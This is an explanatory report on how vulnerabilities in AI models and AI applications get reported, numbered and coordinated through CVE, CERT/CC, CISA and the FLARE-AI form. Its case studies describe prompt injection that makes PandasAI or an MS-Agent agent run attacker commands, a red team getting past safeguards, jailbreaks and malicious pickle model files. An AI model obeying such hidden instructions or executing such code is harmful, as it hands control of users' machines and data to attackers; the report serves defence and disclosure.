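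Coordination could also suffer if researchers saw an identifier as a mark against their work and stopped publishing their models. Spring and colleagues were somewhat encouraged by the example of medical devices, where response teams and manufacturers had slowly learned to work together, helped by regulation from the US Food and Drug Administration.

Vendors had already used CVE identifiers for a few flaws of this kind. CVE-2019-8760 concerns Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner. Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models" but gave no details. Apple owned the model, the model had an obvious security purpose, and Apple could ship a new version, so the flaw fitted most of the assumptions behind the ordinary process.

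*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes two cases that were handled less consistently. A flaw in Proofpoint's email protection, which let an attacker use the product's scores to build a copy of its model, got a CVE identifier. A method for bypassing Cylance's malware detector got a CERT/CC vulnerability note but no CVE identifier. Both products are meant to keep attackers out, so an unclear security policy can't explain the difference.

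### The CVE Program's current rules

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026. They forbid numbering authorities to reject a report or assign a number solely because of the type of technology involved, and they name artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples.

The definition in the rules combines a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability, with CERT/CC's idea of a violated policy. Authorities should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, and should lean towards assigning one when they can't reach a clear decision. Within the CVE Program, this resolves the analysts' worry about flaws without a fix, but it doesn't help an organisation whose own policy requires a fix.

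Each CVE record must name at least one product, so it is hard to assign a CVE ID to a flaw in an algorithm. Flaws in chatbots are easier to record, because a record can identify a product by date as well as by version, and the CVE Program has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services.

A vendor has more say when it admits a vulnerability than when it denies one. Other authorities should accept a vendor's finding that a vulnerability exists, and in 2020 the rule required them to. If a flaw is already public and the vendor's own authority refuses to assign it a number or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising authority has to decide. If the flaw is still secret, a reporter who disagrees with the vendor has to use a dispute procedure.

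One CVE Program rule could exclude many model-behaviour flaws. It recommends that authorities not count the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, with exceptions such as when the technique is fundamentally ineffective or a particular implementation has its own vulnerability. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it seems to cover spam filters, malware classifiers and the safety filters around chatbots. An authority could cite it to reject most jailbreaks and adversarial examples. A reporter could answer that a filter is fundamentally ineffective if the same trick always defeats it, but the CVE Program gives no success rate at which the exception begins.

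The programme has also worked on guidance for when AI-related vulnerabilities should get identifiers. Before its 2025 conference, the CVE Board, which governs the programme, heard that a working group was drafting a document on the subject. By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook covering prompt injection and bugs in how programs load saved models, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The group stressed that most issues arise in the applications built on models, not in the models themselves.

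If that is right, most reports can get a CVE number on ordinary grounds, because the application has an owner, a version and often an obvious policy. The minutes contain no figures to support that claim. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) examined whether the CVE programme was ready to record AI-related vulnerabilities adequately. He used AI agents to sort CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those involving attacks on models.

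### One base model and three derivatives

Suppose a company publishes a base model that detects people, and other developers make three derivatives:

- A phone-app developer compresses the model to make it smaller.
- A second developer trains it further on night-time footage (known as fine-tuning) and supplies it to two brands of security camera.
- A robot maker retrains it heavily for use in warehouses.

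The T-shirt pattern hides its wearer from the base model, the phone app and both cameras, but not from the robot. The number of identifiers depends on what each identifier covers.

| What an identifier covers | Identifiers | What a camera owner can learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The training algorithm | 1 | The camera may be vulnerable, but so may the robot and countless unrelated products |
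| The base model and its affected derivatives | 1 | The camera is vulnerable, if the owner knows which base model it uses |
| Each affected model | 3 | The camera is vulnerable, if the owner knows which derivative it uses |
| Each affected product, including the base model | 4 | This brand of camera is vulnerable |

The CVE rules don't clearly favour any of these counts. Products that are vulnerable because they share "vulnerable code" must share one identifier, and products that don't share it should get different ones. This works for a software library, because each product contains the same faulty lines. But compressing a model changes how precisely it stores its parameters, and further training can change every one of them. The camera's model might share no parameter values with the base model and still have inherited its weakness.

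Analysts also cannot always trace a weakness to its source. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues point out in *Position: Mind the Gap* that an unwanted behaviour may come from poor data, reused parameters or the code that built the model, and that it may be impossible to prove which one caused it.

The rules for doubtful cases can lead to opposite answers. If an authority treats the failures as separate issues and doesn't know whether developers could fix them independently, it should assign one identifier. If it treats them as one issue in several products and doesn't know whether those products share vulnerable code, it should assign different identifiers. The second rule would give three identifiers here, since the two cameras contain the same model.

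Under another rule, a flaw in functionality that other products use gets a single identifier if there is no secure way to use that functionality. If a secure way exists, each vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier. Someone might argue that adding an infrared sensor is a secure way to use the base model, which would raise the number of identifiers. The correct number could therefore change when researchers find a new defence.

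Who can fix the flaw doesn't determine how many vulnerabilities to count either, because both developers might be able to. The base model's developer might retrain it to stop the pattern working, but the camera developer would then have to repeat the night-time training and check that the weakness hadn't returned. The camera developer could also fix its own version without waiting for a new base model.

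The most useful arrangement is probably to give the inherited flaw one identifier and each derivative its own status. CERT/CC already lists a status for each vendor in its notes, so the robot could appear as "not affected" and both camera brands as "affected". A flaw that first appears during a derivative's own training would get a new identifier.

Even this would miss some cases. CSET notes that some models adapt to each user, as when a phone learns its owner's face. One phone might then accept a deceptive image that an identical phone rejects. In slides from 2021, Spring and colleagues list individual instances among the things that don't get CVE identifiers, so the owner of the first phone could not look up its flaw.

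### Does it matter how the attack works?

An attacker can steal a model by copying the file from a poorly protected server, or by sending the model many queries and training a new model on the answers. Bieringer and colleagues, who include a member of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, report that practitioners don't seem to distinguish between the two. Practitioners care about the damage, which in both cases is a leaked model.

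CERT/CC's definition supports the practitioners, because it doesn't depend on how an attack works. If the policy is that outsiders must not obtain the model, both attacks violate it. Bieringer and colleagues reply that people who ignore how an attack works may miss its cause or choose the wrong remedy. Better file permissions would stop the first attack but not the second. To counter the second, the owner might limit the number of queries or the detail in the answers.

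These positions are compatible because they concern different decisions. A coordinator can use the damage to decide whether to accept the report and how urgent it is, then use the method to decide whom to contact and what to recommend.

However, a coordinator can't judge the damage from the model alone. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of a vision system that an attacker can make confuse red with green. This is dangerous in a self-driving car but much less so at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples. This difference is another reason to record a status for each product.

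Researchers also disagree about whether AI vulnerabilities are fundamentally different from other security vulnerabilities. Bieringer and colleagues say they are. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop that CSET and Stanford held in July 2022, says that vulnerabilities in deep learning models are not "different in kind". The disagreement is mostly about wording. Both papers say that fixes may be expensive or impossible and that the danger depends heavily on context, and a coordinator who accepted both points would do the same work under either description.

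Musser and colleagues also describe "deep uncertainty" about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. They give the example of a person whose sunglasses make it harder for a face recognition system to identify them. The system's operator might call this an attack, while most people would call it ordinary behaviour. Until someone states what the system must withstand, a coordinator has no good basis for accepting or rejecting a report of this effect.

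### "Flaw" as a wider category

Cattell and colleagues want a separate term and process. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope" of the model's design. A flaw can exist without an attacker. For example, a hiring model that its vendor describes as unbiased would have a flaw if it treated one group of applicants unfairly.

They also argue that reports about models need statistical evidence, because everyone expects models to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is valuable. Some mistakes are so serious, however, that a single case is enough.

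The proposed standard for judging a report is the model card, in which the developer describes the model's purpose and limits. A reporter would submit inputs and outputs and explain how they contradict the card. The vendor would accept or reject the report, and the reporter could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could ask to see the vendor's confidential data, which would help because often only the vendor can tell whether ten bad outputs are part of a pattern or within the normal error rate.

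The category "flaw" is wider than "vulnerability" in some ways but narrower in others. Cattell and colleagues let vendors list known problems as out of scope, such as an image model's vulnerability to small-change adversarial examples, which one of their example model cards lists. Those adversarial examples would then no longer count as flaws, although CERT/CC published a vulnerability note about the same problem. A vendor could therefore avoid reports by listing more exclusions.

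A vendor could also write a vague model card. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 with the card for a Mistral base model, which they call too sparse for their process. They propose adding a use to the card once enough people have adopted that use, even if the vendor never planned for it. This would limit the problem, but someone independent of the vendor would have to set and enforce the threshold.

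Adopting this proposal would change a coordinator's job. The coordinator would receive reports about bias and offensive output, need staff who could assess statistical samples, and have to decide whether a vendor was right, which CERT/CC currently leaves to readers. Musser and colleagues recommend the smaller step of having researchers who study attacks on models consult those who study bias.

### Extend the old process or build a new one?

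Bieringer and colleagues think that attempts to adapt existing reporting processes are "doomed to fail", partly because the same kinds of attack work on almost every model, so a record that a particular model is vulnerable adds little. They would rather collect reports of which weaknesses attackers exploit, with details of the system involved. They also cite the number of potential reports, since a software bug is one defect but an attacker can produce a new harmful input with every query. Each input might become a separate case for engineers, lawyers and press officers.

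They also say that flaws are hard to reproduce because companies keep their models and data confidential. They suggest identifying the underlying cause and demonstrating it on a public model instead. Organisations would collect harmful inputs and release them in batches rather than set a waiting period for each flaw. Developers could then use the inputs to strengthen their next models. An independent third party would oversee the reporting.

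By contrast, Musser and colleagues recommend experimenting with extending existing security processes to AI. Participants in their workshop generally avoided proposing sweeping legal or regulatory changes.

"Doomed" is too strong, even on the evidence Bieringer and colleagues present. They class five of the eight shortcomings they discuss as simple, and existing coordinators could adopt several of their remedies, such as asking for a model's exact version or releasing inputs in batches. CERT/CC already publishes notes about flaws that have no patch. Bieringer and colleagues are more convincing about volume, since no team could coordinate a separate case for every successful prompt. CERT/CC avoided this problem in its 2025 jailbreak note by describing two techniques instead of individual prompts.

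If Bieringer and colleagues are right that nearly all models share the known weaknesses, a coordinator should spend less time on notes about individual models and more on collecting evidence of real attacks. But that would poorly serve someone like the camera owner, who needs to know about a weakness before anyone exploits it.

Andrew Lohn and Wyatt Hoffman of CSET argued in 2022 that vendors often can't fix a flawed model or won't pay to do so. In one competition to make image classifiers more robust, the winning entry cut accuracy from 79% to 62%, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. OpenAI found a bug that affected GPT-3 but decided it wasn't serious enough to justify retraining the model for an estimated $4.6 million. These figures are old, but vendors still have to weigh security against cost and accuracy. Lohn and Hoffman would keep the disclosure process but have it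 inform users and their security teams as well as vendors, and put ways of reducing the risk ahead of patches.

According to CSET, the British government did not disclose vulnerabilities it discovered in software that was "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing one flaw in such software would bring no security benefit. A coordinator that applied this policy to trained models might publish almost nothing about them, and the camera owner would never hear about the T-shirt. Under CSET's own approach, the owner would instead learn of the problem before any patch existed and could add an infrared sensor or post a guard.

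## How does a report about an AI model reach a coordinator?

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model can report it to CERT/CC, to CISA, to the company that made the model, or to one of several public databases of AI failures. In July 2026 a group of researchers added another route, a website called Flaw Reporting for AI (FLARE-AI) that prepares one report for many recipients, including CERT/CC.

### CERT/CC's form

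CERT/CC designed its public *Vulnerability Reporting Form* for products with names and version numbers, such as the form's examples, "FooBar Router ABC1200" and version 1.2.4. The reporter describes the flaw in up to 20,000 characters, if possible with a working demonstration. Other fields cover what an attacker needs beforehand, what the attacker gains, and which tools or techniques the reporter used. The reporter can attach one file of up to 10 MB.

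A report about a hosted chatbot fits this form less well. CERT/CC accepts "unknown" as a version number, and a release date can also help. But details such as the chatbot's settings and how many attempts succeeded have to go in the general description, where a reporter may forget them.

According to CERT/CC's *Submitting a case*, the reporter then receives an email with a tracking number that begins with VRF. While CERT/CC decides whether to take the case, the report stays "Pending" and staff may ask questions. Among other things, CERT/CC considers whether a case would benefit from a mediator and whether the reporter wants to stay anonymous. It tells reporters to expect a response within three days. Reporters without a VINCE account can't talk to the vendors or follow the case, but they can open an account later with the same email address.

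### CISA's separate portal

CERT/CC's form also served CISA until September 2026. CISA is now moving its active cases to its new portal, VINCE-NT, and leaving old ones in VINCE, according to SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026). CISA says the new portal is for vulnerabilities "which may receive a CVE ID". That probably excludes most complaints about biased or offensive answers, although CISA lists artificial intelligence among the technologies it covers.

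CISA runs another platform for flaws in federal agencies' own systems, so a reporter can easily pick the wrong one. Help Net Security reported that Valadon, the GitGuardian researcher who found CISA's exposed cloud keys, tried a platform that was not meant for problems at CISA.

### Developers' own channels

AI companies take reports directly, often through more than one form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two at OpenAI. Any user can report objectionable content through one, and security researchers use the other, which is run by Bugcrowd, a company that manages rewards for finding bugs. Anthropic uses a similar company, HackerOne. Google runs its own reward programme, where it accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, and it directs reports of content violations elsewhere.

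A person who has found a jailbreak therefore has to guess whether the company will treat it as a security problem or a content problem. In July 2026 CISA and four allied agencies advised suppliers to keep vulnerability reports separate from customer support, where staff may overlook them. This is good advice for ordinary bugs, but it helps with model flaws only if the company explains which flaws belong in which channel.

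Reports also tend to stay with the company that receives them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so the reporter has to contact each company separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling out forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. A coordinator can save the reporter this work, as CERT/CC did in the 2025 jailbreak case.

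### Twelve reporting systems compared

In a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, coordinators and organisations that collect reports of AI failures. Two of its authors, Lauren McIlvenny and Greg Strom, work at the SEI, so the paper is not an outside assessment of CERT/CC's process.

The table shows seven of the forms they examined, plus their own. Some counts are ranges because certain questions appear only after particular answers. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

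| Form | Required fields | All fields | Accepts anonymous reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA (incident form) | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI, security | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI, content | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The figures for CISA are misleading here because Longpre and colleagues counted the fields on its cybersecurity incident form, which is for organisations that have suffered an attack. At the time, in July 2025, CISA took vulnerability reports through VINCE, which accepts anonymous reports. Someone reporting a model flaw would have had to fill in CERT/CC's 13 required fields rather than the 18 to 20 on CISA's incident form. The survey doesn't cover VINCE-NT, which opened later.

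If a form is short, staff may have to ask for whatever it leaves out. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's exact version, where the reporter was and how the reporter accessed the model. People can use Anthropic's Claude, for example, on a website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. Most of the forms collect only the model's name or leave the details developers need to an open text box.

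Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about whether the flaw is already public or soon will be. Coordinators and developers said they need this information to decide which reports to handle first.

Longpre and colleagues also found that AI researchers often didn't know about the developers' channels, and knew less about CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE than software security experts did. This finding comes from conversations, without figures, so the size of the difference is unclear, but it fits the gap between the two fields that Spring and colleagues described in 2020. CERT/CC may therefore receive few reports from the people best placed to find flaws in models.

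### The proposal behind FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI grew out of a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI. The resulting paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which McIlvenny co-wrote, urged the AI field to adopt three practices from software security. Evaluators would submit flaw reports, and developers would run disclosure programmes and protect evaluators from legal action.

The researchers also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive standard reports and pass them to everyone affected, including companies that build products on another company's model. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that such a centre is needed because a flaw in one system is often present in similar systems. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, the researchers were discussing a trial of the centre with possible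 partners.

FLARE-AI is software that provides the standard report and is meant to deliver it. It has no analysts of its own, so when a report goes to CERT/CC, CERT/CC still has to check the flaw and deal with the vendors.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about early versions of the form. Two came from CERT/CC, one from CISA, nine from AI developers and 14 from universities. Security researchers also tried to report real flaws they had found earlier.

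People who submit reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more detail. FLARE-AI therefore has six required fields and shows many of the others only when an earlier answer makes them relevant. Coordinators asked for categories that match CVE and CWE, and for a question about whether the reporter had already told anyone else. Academics objected to questions about the cause of a flaw, because an outsider often can't tell whether it came from a closed model's training data or its hidden instructions.

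The consultation shows that people on both sides wanted a better form and helped to improve this one. It doesn't show that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. Most of the organisations were in North America and Europe, so the consultation also provides little evidence about whether the form would suit reporters elsewhere.

### One report, step by step

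Longpre and colleagues include a sample report about an attack on OpenAI's models. A researcher used two features of OpenAI's programming interface, one that showed the probabilities a model gave to possible next pieces of text and one that let customers adjust those probabilities. The researcher combined many answers to calculate the secret parameters in the final layer of two models, Ada and Babbage.

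FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers determine which questions follow and whether FLARE-AI treats the report as an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. If the third answer is yes, FLARE-AI blocks the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

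In the sample, the answers to the first two questions are yes. The first answer is debatable because the researcher found the flaw by testing, and the only recorded harm is the loss of OpenAI's confidential information. Someone else could reasonably answer no, and FLARE-AI would then presumably treat the same attack as a vulnerability instead of an incident.

The reporter next identifies the system, describes the flaw and its effects, and can add steps for reproducing it. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file in JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information and links the label to a shared definition. Software at another organisation can then find details such as the model's name or the planned publication date without anyone retyping them. Longpre and colleagues also designed FLARE-AI to convert reports into the format that CERT/CC uses.

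A file can be easy for a computer to read and still have unclear contents. The sample names GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but its measurements are of Ada and Babbage. A program that sorted reports by the system named would miss both models, so an analyst would still have to read the description and probably write back to the reporter.

FLARE-AI then suggests recipients based on the system and the type of flaw, and the reporter can change the selection. Under its routing rules, security vulnerabilities go to CERT/CC and harms that have already happened go to incident databases. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, and reporters can download the file and send it themselves.

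Sending a report to everyone at once could conflict with coordinated disclosure, because incident databases publish what they collect while CERT/CC normally keeps a flaw private for 45 days. To avoid this, the design gives databases only public information and gives developers the full technical details, but an attacker might still learn where to look from a short public summary. The planned publication date in the sample is within 30 days, which CERT/CC would have to accept or try to extend.

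### The link to VINCE

The researcher in the sample chose to notify OpenAI and a general database of AI flaws. If the researcher also chose CERT/CC, the report would go to VINCE. Strom built the SEI's side of the connection, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Analysts from CERT/CC and AISIRT, the SEI's AI Security Incident Response Team, would review the report and decide whether to arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

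McIlvenny expects this to let the SEI check whether other products share a reported flaw. In the sample case, analysts could ask other companies whether their interfaces reveal the same probabilities. CERT/CC could then assign CVE identifiers or publish a vulnerability note. The university also sees FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as possible parts of a planned federal clearinghouse for AI vulnerabilities.

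Carnegie Mellon University describes the connection as already in place, but at launch Zhu and colleagues called FLARE-AI a demo and wrote that only a few organisations, which they didn't name, had agreed to receive reports from it directly. For the rest, FLARE-AI produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. CERT/CC may well have been one of the few, given Strom's work, but neither the university nor Zhu and colleagues mention a case that arrived this way.

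Full delivery does not seem to have been announced as of early October 2026. Anyone who needs CERT/CC to act would be safer using CERT/CC's own form and attaching the FLARE-AI file. The VRF number then confirms that the report has arrived.

The split between VINCE and VINCE-NT also complicates reporting to CISA. Zhu and colleagues named CISA as an intended recipient before VINCE-NT opened. The connection Carnegie Mellon describes leads only to VINCE, so it will not work for reports to CISA once the changeover is complete.

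### What a wider intake brings

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw in almost the same words that CERT/CC uses for a vulnerability, but the policy that a flaw violates can concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security. They chose this broad definition so that reporters wouldn't have to categorize a problem before reporting it, which leaves that work to whoever receives the report.

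*You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) gives examples of what people could report, including a chatbot that leaks personal information, one that writes a bomb recipe and one that encourages delusional thinking. The leak is plainly a security matter. Encouraging delusional thinking is serious, but it may involve no attacker and break no security policy, so CERT/CC could reasonably decline the report.

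The bomb recipe example shows how little the opening questions can filter. Someone with bad intent could obviously use the recipe, so FLARE-AI might send the report to CERT/CC as a vulnerability. CERT/CC would then more often face the unsettled question of whether a jailbreak violates a security policy.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that such schemes can attract a large number of reports, many of them minor. Security researchers similarly warned Longpre and colleagues about near-identical reports that differ only in the wording of a prompt. They suggested software that groups reports by meaning. That would reduce the repetition, but CERT/CC's limited staff would still have to review complaints outside its scope.

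Chowdhury also said a reporting scheme needs credible organisations behind it. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 would require NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and to maintain a central database. If Congress passed it, safety complaints could go to the federal government, and FLARE-AI could send CERT/CC mainly the reports that need negotiation with vendors.

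## How do coordinators separate ordinary software bugs from flaws in model behaviour?

CERT/CC's notes have no field that marks a flaw as a bug in code or a problem with a model's behaviour. However, they usually describe what failed, what an attacker gains and what users can do, so readers can often tell the two apart.

One test is to imagine replacing the model with a program that always returns the same harmless text. If the attack still works, the flaw is a conventional software bug. If the attack fails because it needed the model to pass the attacker's instructions to other code, the flaw is partly in the model and partly in the code. If the model's output was itself the harm, the flaw is in the model's behaviour.

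### Why loading a model file can run code

PyTorch Lightning is a free library from the company Lightning AI that developers use to train and run models. CERT/CC's *Multiple deserialization vulnerabilities in PyTorch Lightning 2.4.0 and earlier versions* (2025) describes five flaws that all arose because the library loaded model files without checking that they were safe.

Along with a model's numbers, training programs often save other things in the model file, such as settings and the state of the training run, so that they can resume after an interruption. Python, the language most of these programs use, has a built-in tool called pickle for saving such objects. Turning the saved file back into working objects is called deserialization.

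A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. One kind of instruction makes Python call a function by name. In a legitimate file, that function might create a table to hold the model's parameters. An attacker can instead name a function that runs a command on the computer, and Python will call it in the same way. The command runs while the file is loading, before the model has processed any input. The file can also contain a working model, so the user may notice nothing wrong.

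PyTorch Lightning is built on PyTorch, whose loading function has a "weights_only" option that restricts what a file can do. PyTorch Lightning didn't require that option. Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer reported the five flaws. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe Deserialization in DeepSpeed utility function when loading the model file* (2025) traces one of them to a function that combines the parts of a saved model into a single file, and rates its severity at 7.8. The other four were in a component that used pickle directly and in code that loads files from several machines, in stages or from remote storage.

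This report suited CERT/CC's usual process. It listed the faulty functions and the affected versions, and an analyst could test each flaw by loading a crafted file and checking whether the command inside it ran. CERT/CC credits Matt Churilla with verifying the flaws.

The outcome was still poor. CERT/CC notified Lightning AI on 10 April 2024 and published the note on 3 April 2025, 358 days later and almost eight times its default of 45 days. It gives no reason for the delay. The company had sent no statement, so its status is "Unknown" for all five flaws. The note lists no CVE identifier or patch. CERT/CC advised users to check where files came from, analyse them before loading, load model weights with the restricted option, and open untrusted files in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do.

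Similar flaws appeared in later versions. OSV's *CVE-2026-31221* (2026), a record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, covers versions up to 2.6.0, in which the library's usual method for loading a saved model still didn't turn on the restriction. The record dates from May 2026, more than two years after CERT/CC first contacted the company.

Its severity score is 8.8. The ratings behind this score match HiddenLayer's, except that OSV lists the attack as network-based and HiddenLayer lists it as local. Either rating is defensible for a malicious file that someone downloads and opens.

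Rapid7's *CVE-2026-58659* describes another flaw, in PyTorch Lightning versions up to 2.6.5, that can be exploited even with the restriction on. A saved model could name a Python module, which PyTorch Lightning would then import and run. The developers fixed this in the library's source code. Users who followed CERT/CC's advice about the restricted option would still have been exposed, although checking the source of each file would have helped.

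### A leak in the chips

Conventional bugs can also occur in the hardware that runs a model. On 16 January 2024 CERT/CC published a note about LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), a memory flaw that makes one user's data visible to another. It affects graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic for large models. The security company Trail of Bits found and named the flaw.

A graphics processor runs small programs called kernels, which keep intermediate results in a fast working area called local memory. The affected chips didn't clear this memory between kernels. An attacker who could run a program on the same chip could therefore read what another user's program had left behind. Trail of Bits used the leak to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user on the same machine.

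The flaw affected some processors from AMD, Apple, Imagination and Qualcomm. The makers could fix it by clearing local memory between kernels, but their responses varied. Apple, for example, had fixed its newest chips by publication but not all of its older ones.

The fault in this case was outside the model, and retraining the model would not have helped. A photo-editing program on the same chip could have leaked parts of the photographs.

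### When a question becomes a program

PandasAI, an open-source library from SinaptikAI, lets people ask questions about their data in ordinary language, such as what average sales are by region. A large language model turns the question into Python code or a database query, and PandasAI runs the code and returns the answer.

CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) describes how an attacker who can type into PandasAI's chat can word a request so that the model produces harmful code, which PandasAI then runs. The library had protections, including limits on which Python modules the code could use and measures against jailbreaks. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, got past them and reported the flaw.

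CERT/CC gives two causes. Code and data are hard to keep separate in chatbots and agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks, and PandasAI trusted any code the model wrote.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of text. In an ordinary database application, the developer can send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Developers can train a language model to give some parts of its input priority, but this doesn't guarantee that it will ignore instructions in the others.

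An attacker can inject a prompt directly, as in PandasAI, or hide instructions in an email, web page or code file that the application later gives to the model. The second method is more dangerous in that the attacker doesn't need access to the application.

SinaptikAI dealt mainly with the second cause by adding three security settings (Standard, Advanced and None) and releasing a sandbox. Neither measure gives the model a reliable way to recognise a malicious request, but the sandbox limits what the resulting code can do.

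A sandbox that blocks access to the rest of the server is better than relying on the model to refuse, because it works equally well on the first attempt and the three-hundredth. If a model refused 99% of malicious requests and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and about a 95% chance in 300. However, the person who installs PandasAI has to choose suitable settings and can turn the security features off.

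The flaw affected versions 2.4.3 and earlier. GCVE's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025) shows that CERT/CC assigned the identifier itself. It reserved the identifier on 9 December 2024 and published the record on 11 February 2025, the same day as the note.

*CVE-2024-12366*, a page on an exploit-tracking site, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 and includes CISA's assessment. CISA recorded no known exploitation, judged that attackers could automate the attack, and rated its technical impact as total. None of these findings requires judging how the model ought to behave, because an attacker running code on someone else's server is a familiar security problem even if a language model wrote the code.

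### Four triage questions

These cases suggest four questions that a coordinator could use to sort reports about AI. The questions are inferred from the notes, and CERT/CC has not published them as a checklist. It comes closest to stating one of them in the PandasAI note, where it remarks on separating code from data.

1. Is there a faulty component?
2. Does the component have versions, so that users can tell whether theirs is affected?
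3. Did the attacker cross a boundary of access, for example by running commands or reading someone else's data, or only obtain forbidden text?
4. Who can repair the flaw?

| Case | Faulty component | Affected versions | What the attacker gains | Who can repair it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch Lightning | Functions that load files | 2.4.0 and earlier | Ability to run code on the user's computer | Lightning AI |
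| LeftoverLocals | Handling of local memory | Particular chips, drivers and firmware | Another user's data | The chip makers |
| PandasAI | The code that runs the model's output | 2.4.3 and earlier | Ability to run code on the server | SinaptikAI |
| 2025 note on several chatbots | Safeguards against forbidden content | No version numbers | Forbidden text | Each chatbot's developer |

The question about access is probably the most useful one for separating ordinary software bugs from flaws in model behaviour. Nearly everyone agrees that it is a security problem if a stranger can run commands on a server, but people disagree about whether it is one when a chatbot writes something its developer forbids.

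But text can also give an attacker access, as with the credentials that the AiDex chatbot revealed. So the coordinator has to check what the text contains and who was allowed to see it.

When a model and a program fail together, asking who can repair the flaw gives a clearer answer than asking which component is at fault. In the PandasAI case, the model wrote harmful code and the library ran it, so either could be blamed. SinaptikAI could confine the code whatever model its customers used, whereas a model developer would have to make the model refuse every harmful request and still write useful code.

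The questions help coordinators decide whom to contact, what evidence to request and what kind of remedy to expect. The answers don't determine whether CERT/CC will publish. It published the 2025 note on several chatbots even though the attacker gained only forbidden text and the flaw had no version number.

### A hard case: an agent with a shell

MS-Agent, a framework from Alibaba's ModelScope for building AI agents, includes a tool that gives an agent access to a shell, which runs text commands on a computer. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes how an attacker can use a chat message or outside content to make the agent run commands on its host.

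Suppose a programmer asks such an agent to review code from the internet, and an attacker has hidden instructions in one of the files. The model treats the instructions as part of its task and sends a command to the shell tool. The tool checks the command, but the attacker has written it in a form the check misses, so the computer runs it.

According to VPNCentral's *MS-Agent vulnerability could let attackers hijack AI agents and run system commands*, the MS-Agent vulnerability is tracked as CVE-2026-2256, and attackers can bypass the tool's default safety checks. BeyondMachines' *Critical MS-Agent Vulnerability Allows Full System Takeover via AI Prompt Injection* lists versions up to v1.6.0rc1 as affected. CERT/CC obtained no patch or statement from the vendor, and someone has published a working demonstration of the attack.

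The four questions have fairly clear answers here. The shell tool is a faulty component with known versions, and an attacker can use it to run commands. ModelScope could repair the tool. Users can also protect themselves, and BeyondMachines recommends isolating the agent, giving it minimal permissions and turning off the shell tool. It also suggests replacing the denylist, which blocks particular commands, with an allowlist, which permits only approved ones. CERT/CC calls the flaw a command injection vulnerability, a term security teams already used for ordinary software.

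ModelScope's shell tool includes checks meant to stop some commands, so ModelScope could not very convincingly object that a shell tool is supposed to run whatever commands the model chooses. The objection would be stronger if the tool had no checks and its documentation told users to run it only in a sandbox.

An agent framework's version also may not determine whether an attack works, because developers can often connect the same framework to different models, and one model may follow a hidden instruction that another ignores. An analyst who tested the attack only with a model that ignored the instruction might wrongly conclude that the framework was safe. Testing the shell tool directly with a crafted command would avoid this problem, because whether the tool's check stops the command doesn't depend on the model.

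An allowlist, which limits the agent to approved commands, would also leave some attacks possible. If one of those commands uploads code to a website, hidden instructions could lead the agent to upload the programmer's private code to a public page. The shell tool would have worked as intended, so the fault would be in giving the agent that permission, or in not asking a person before each upload.

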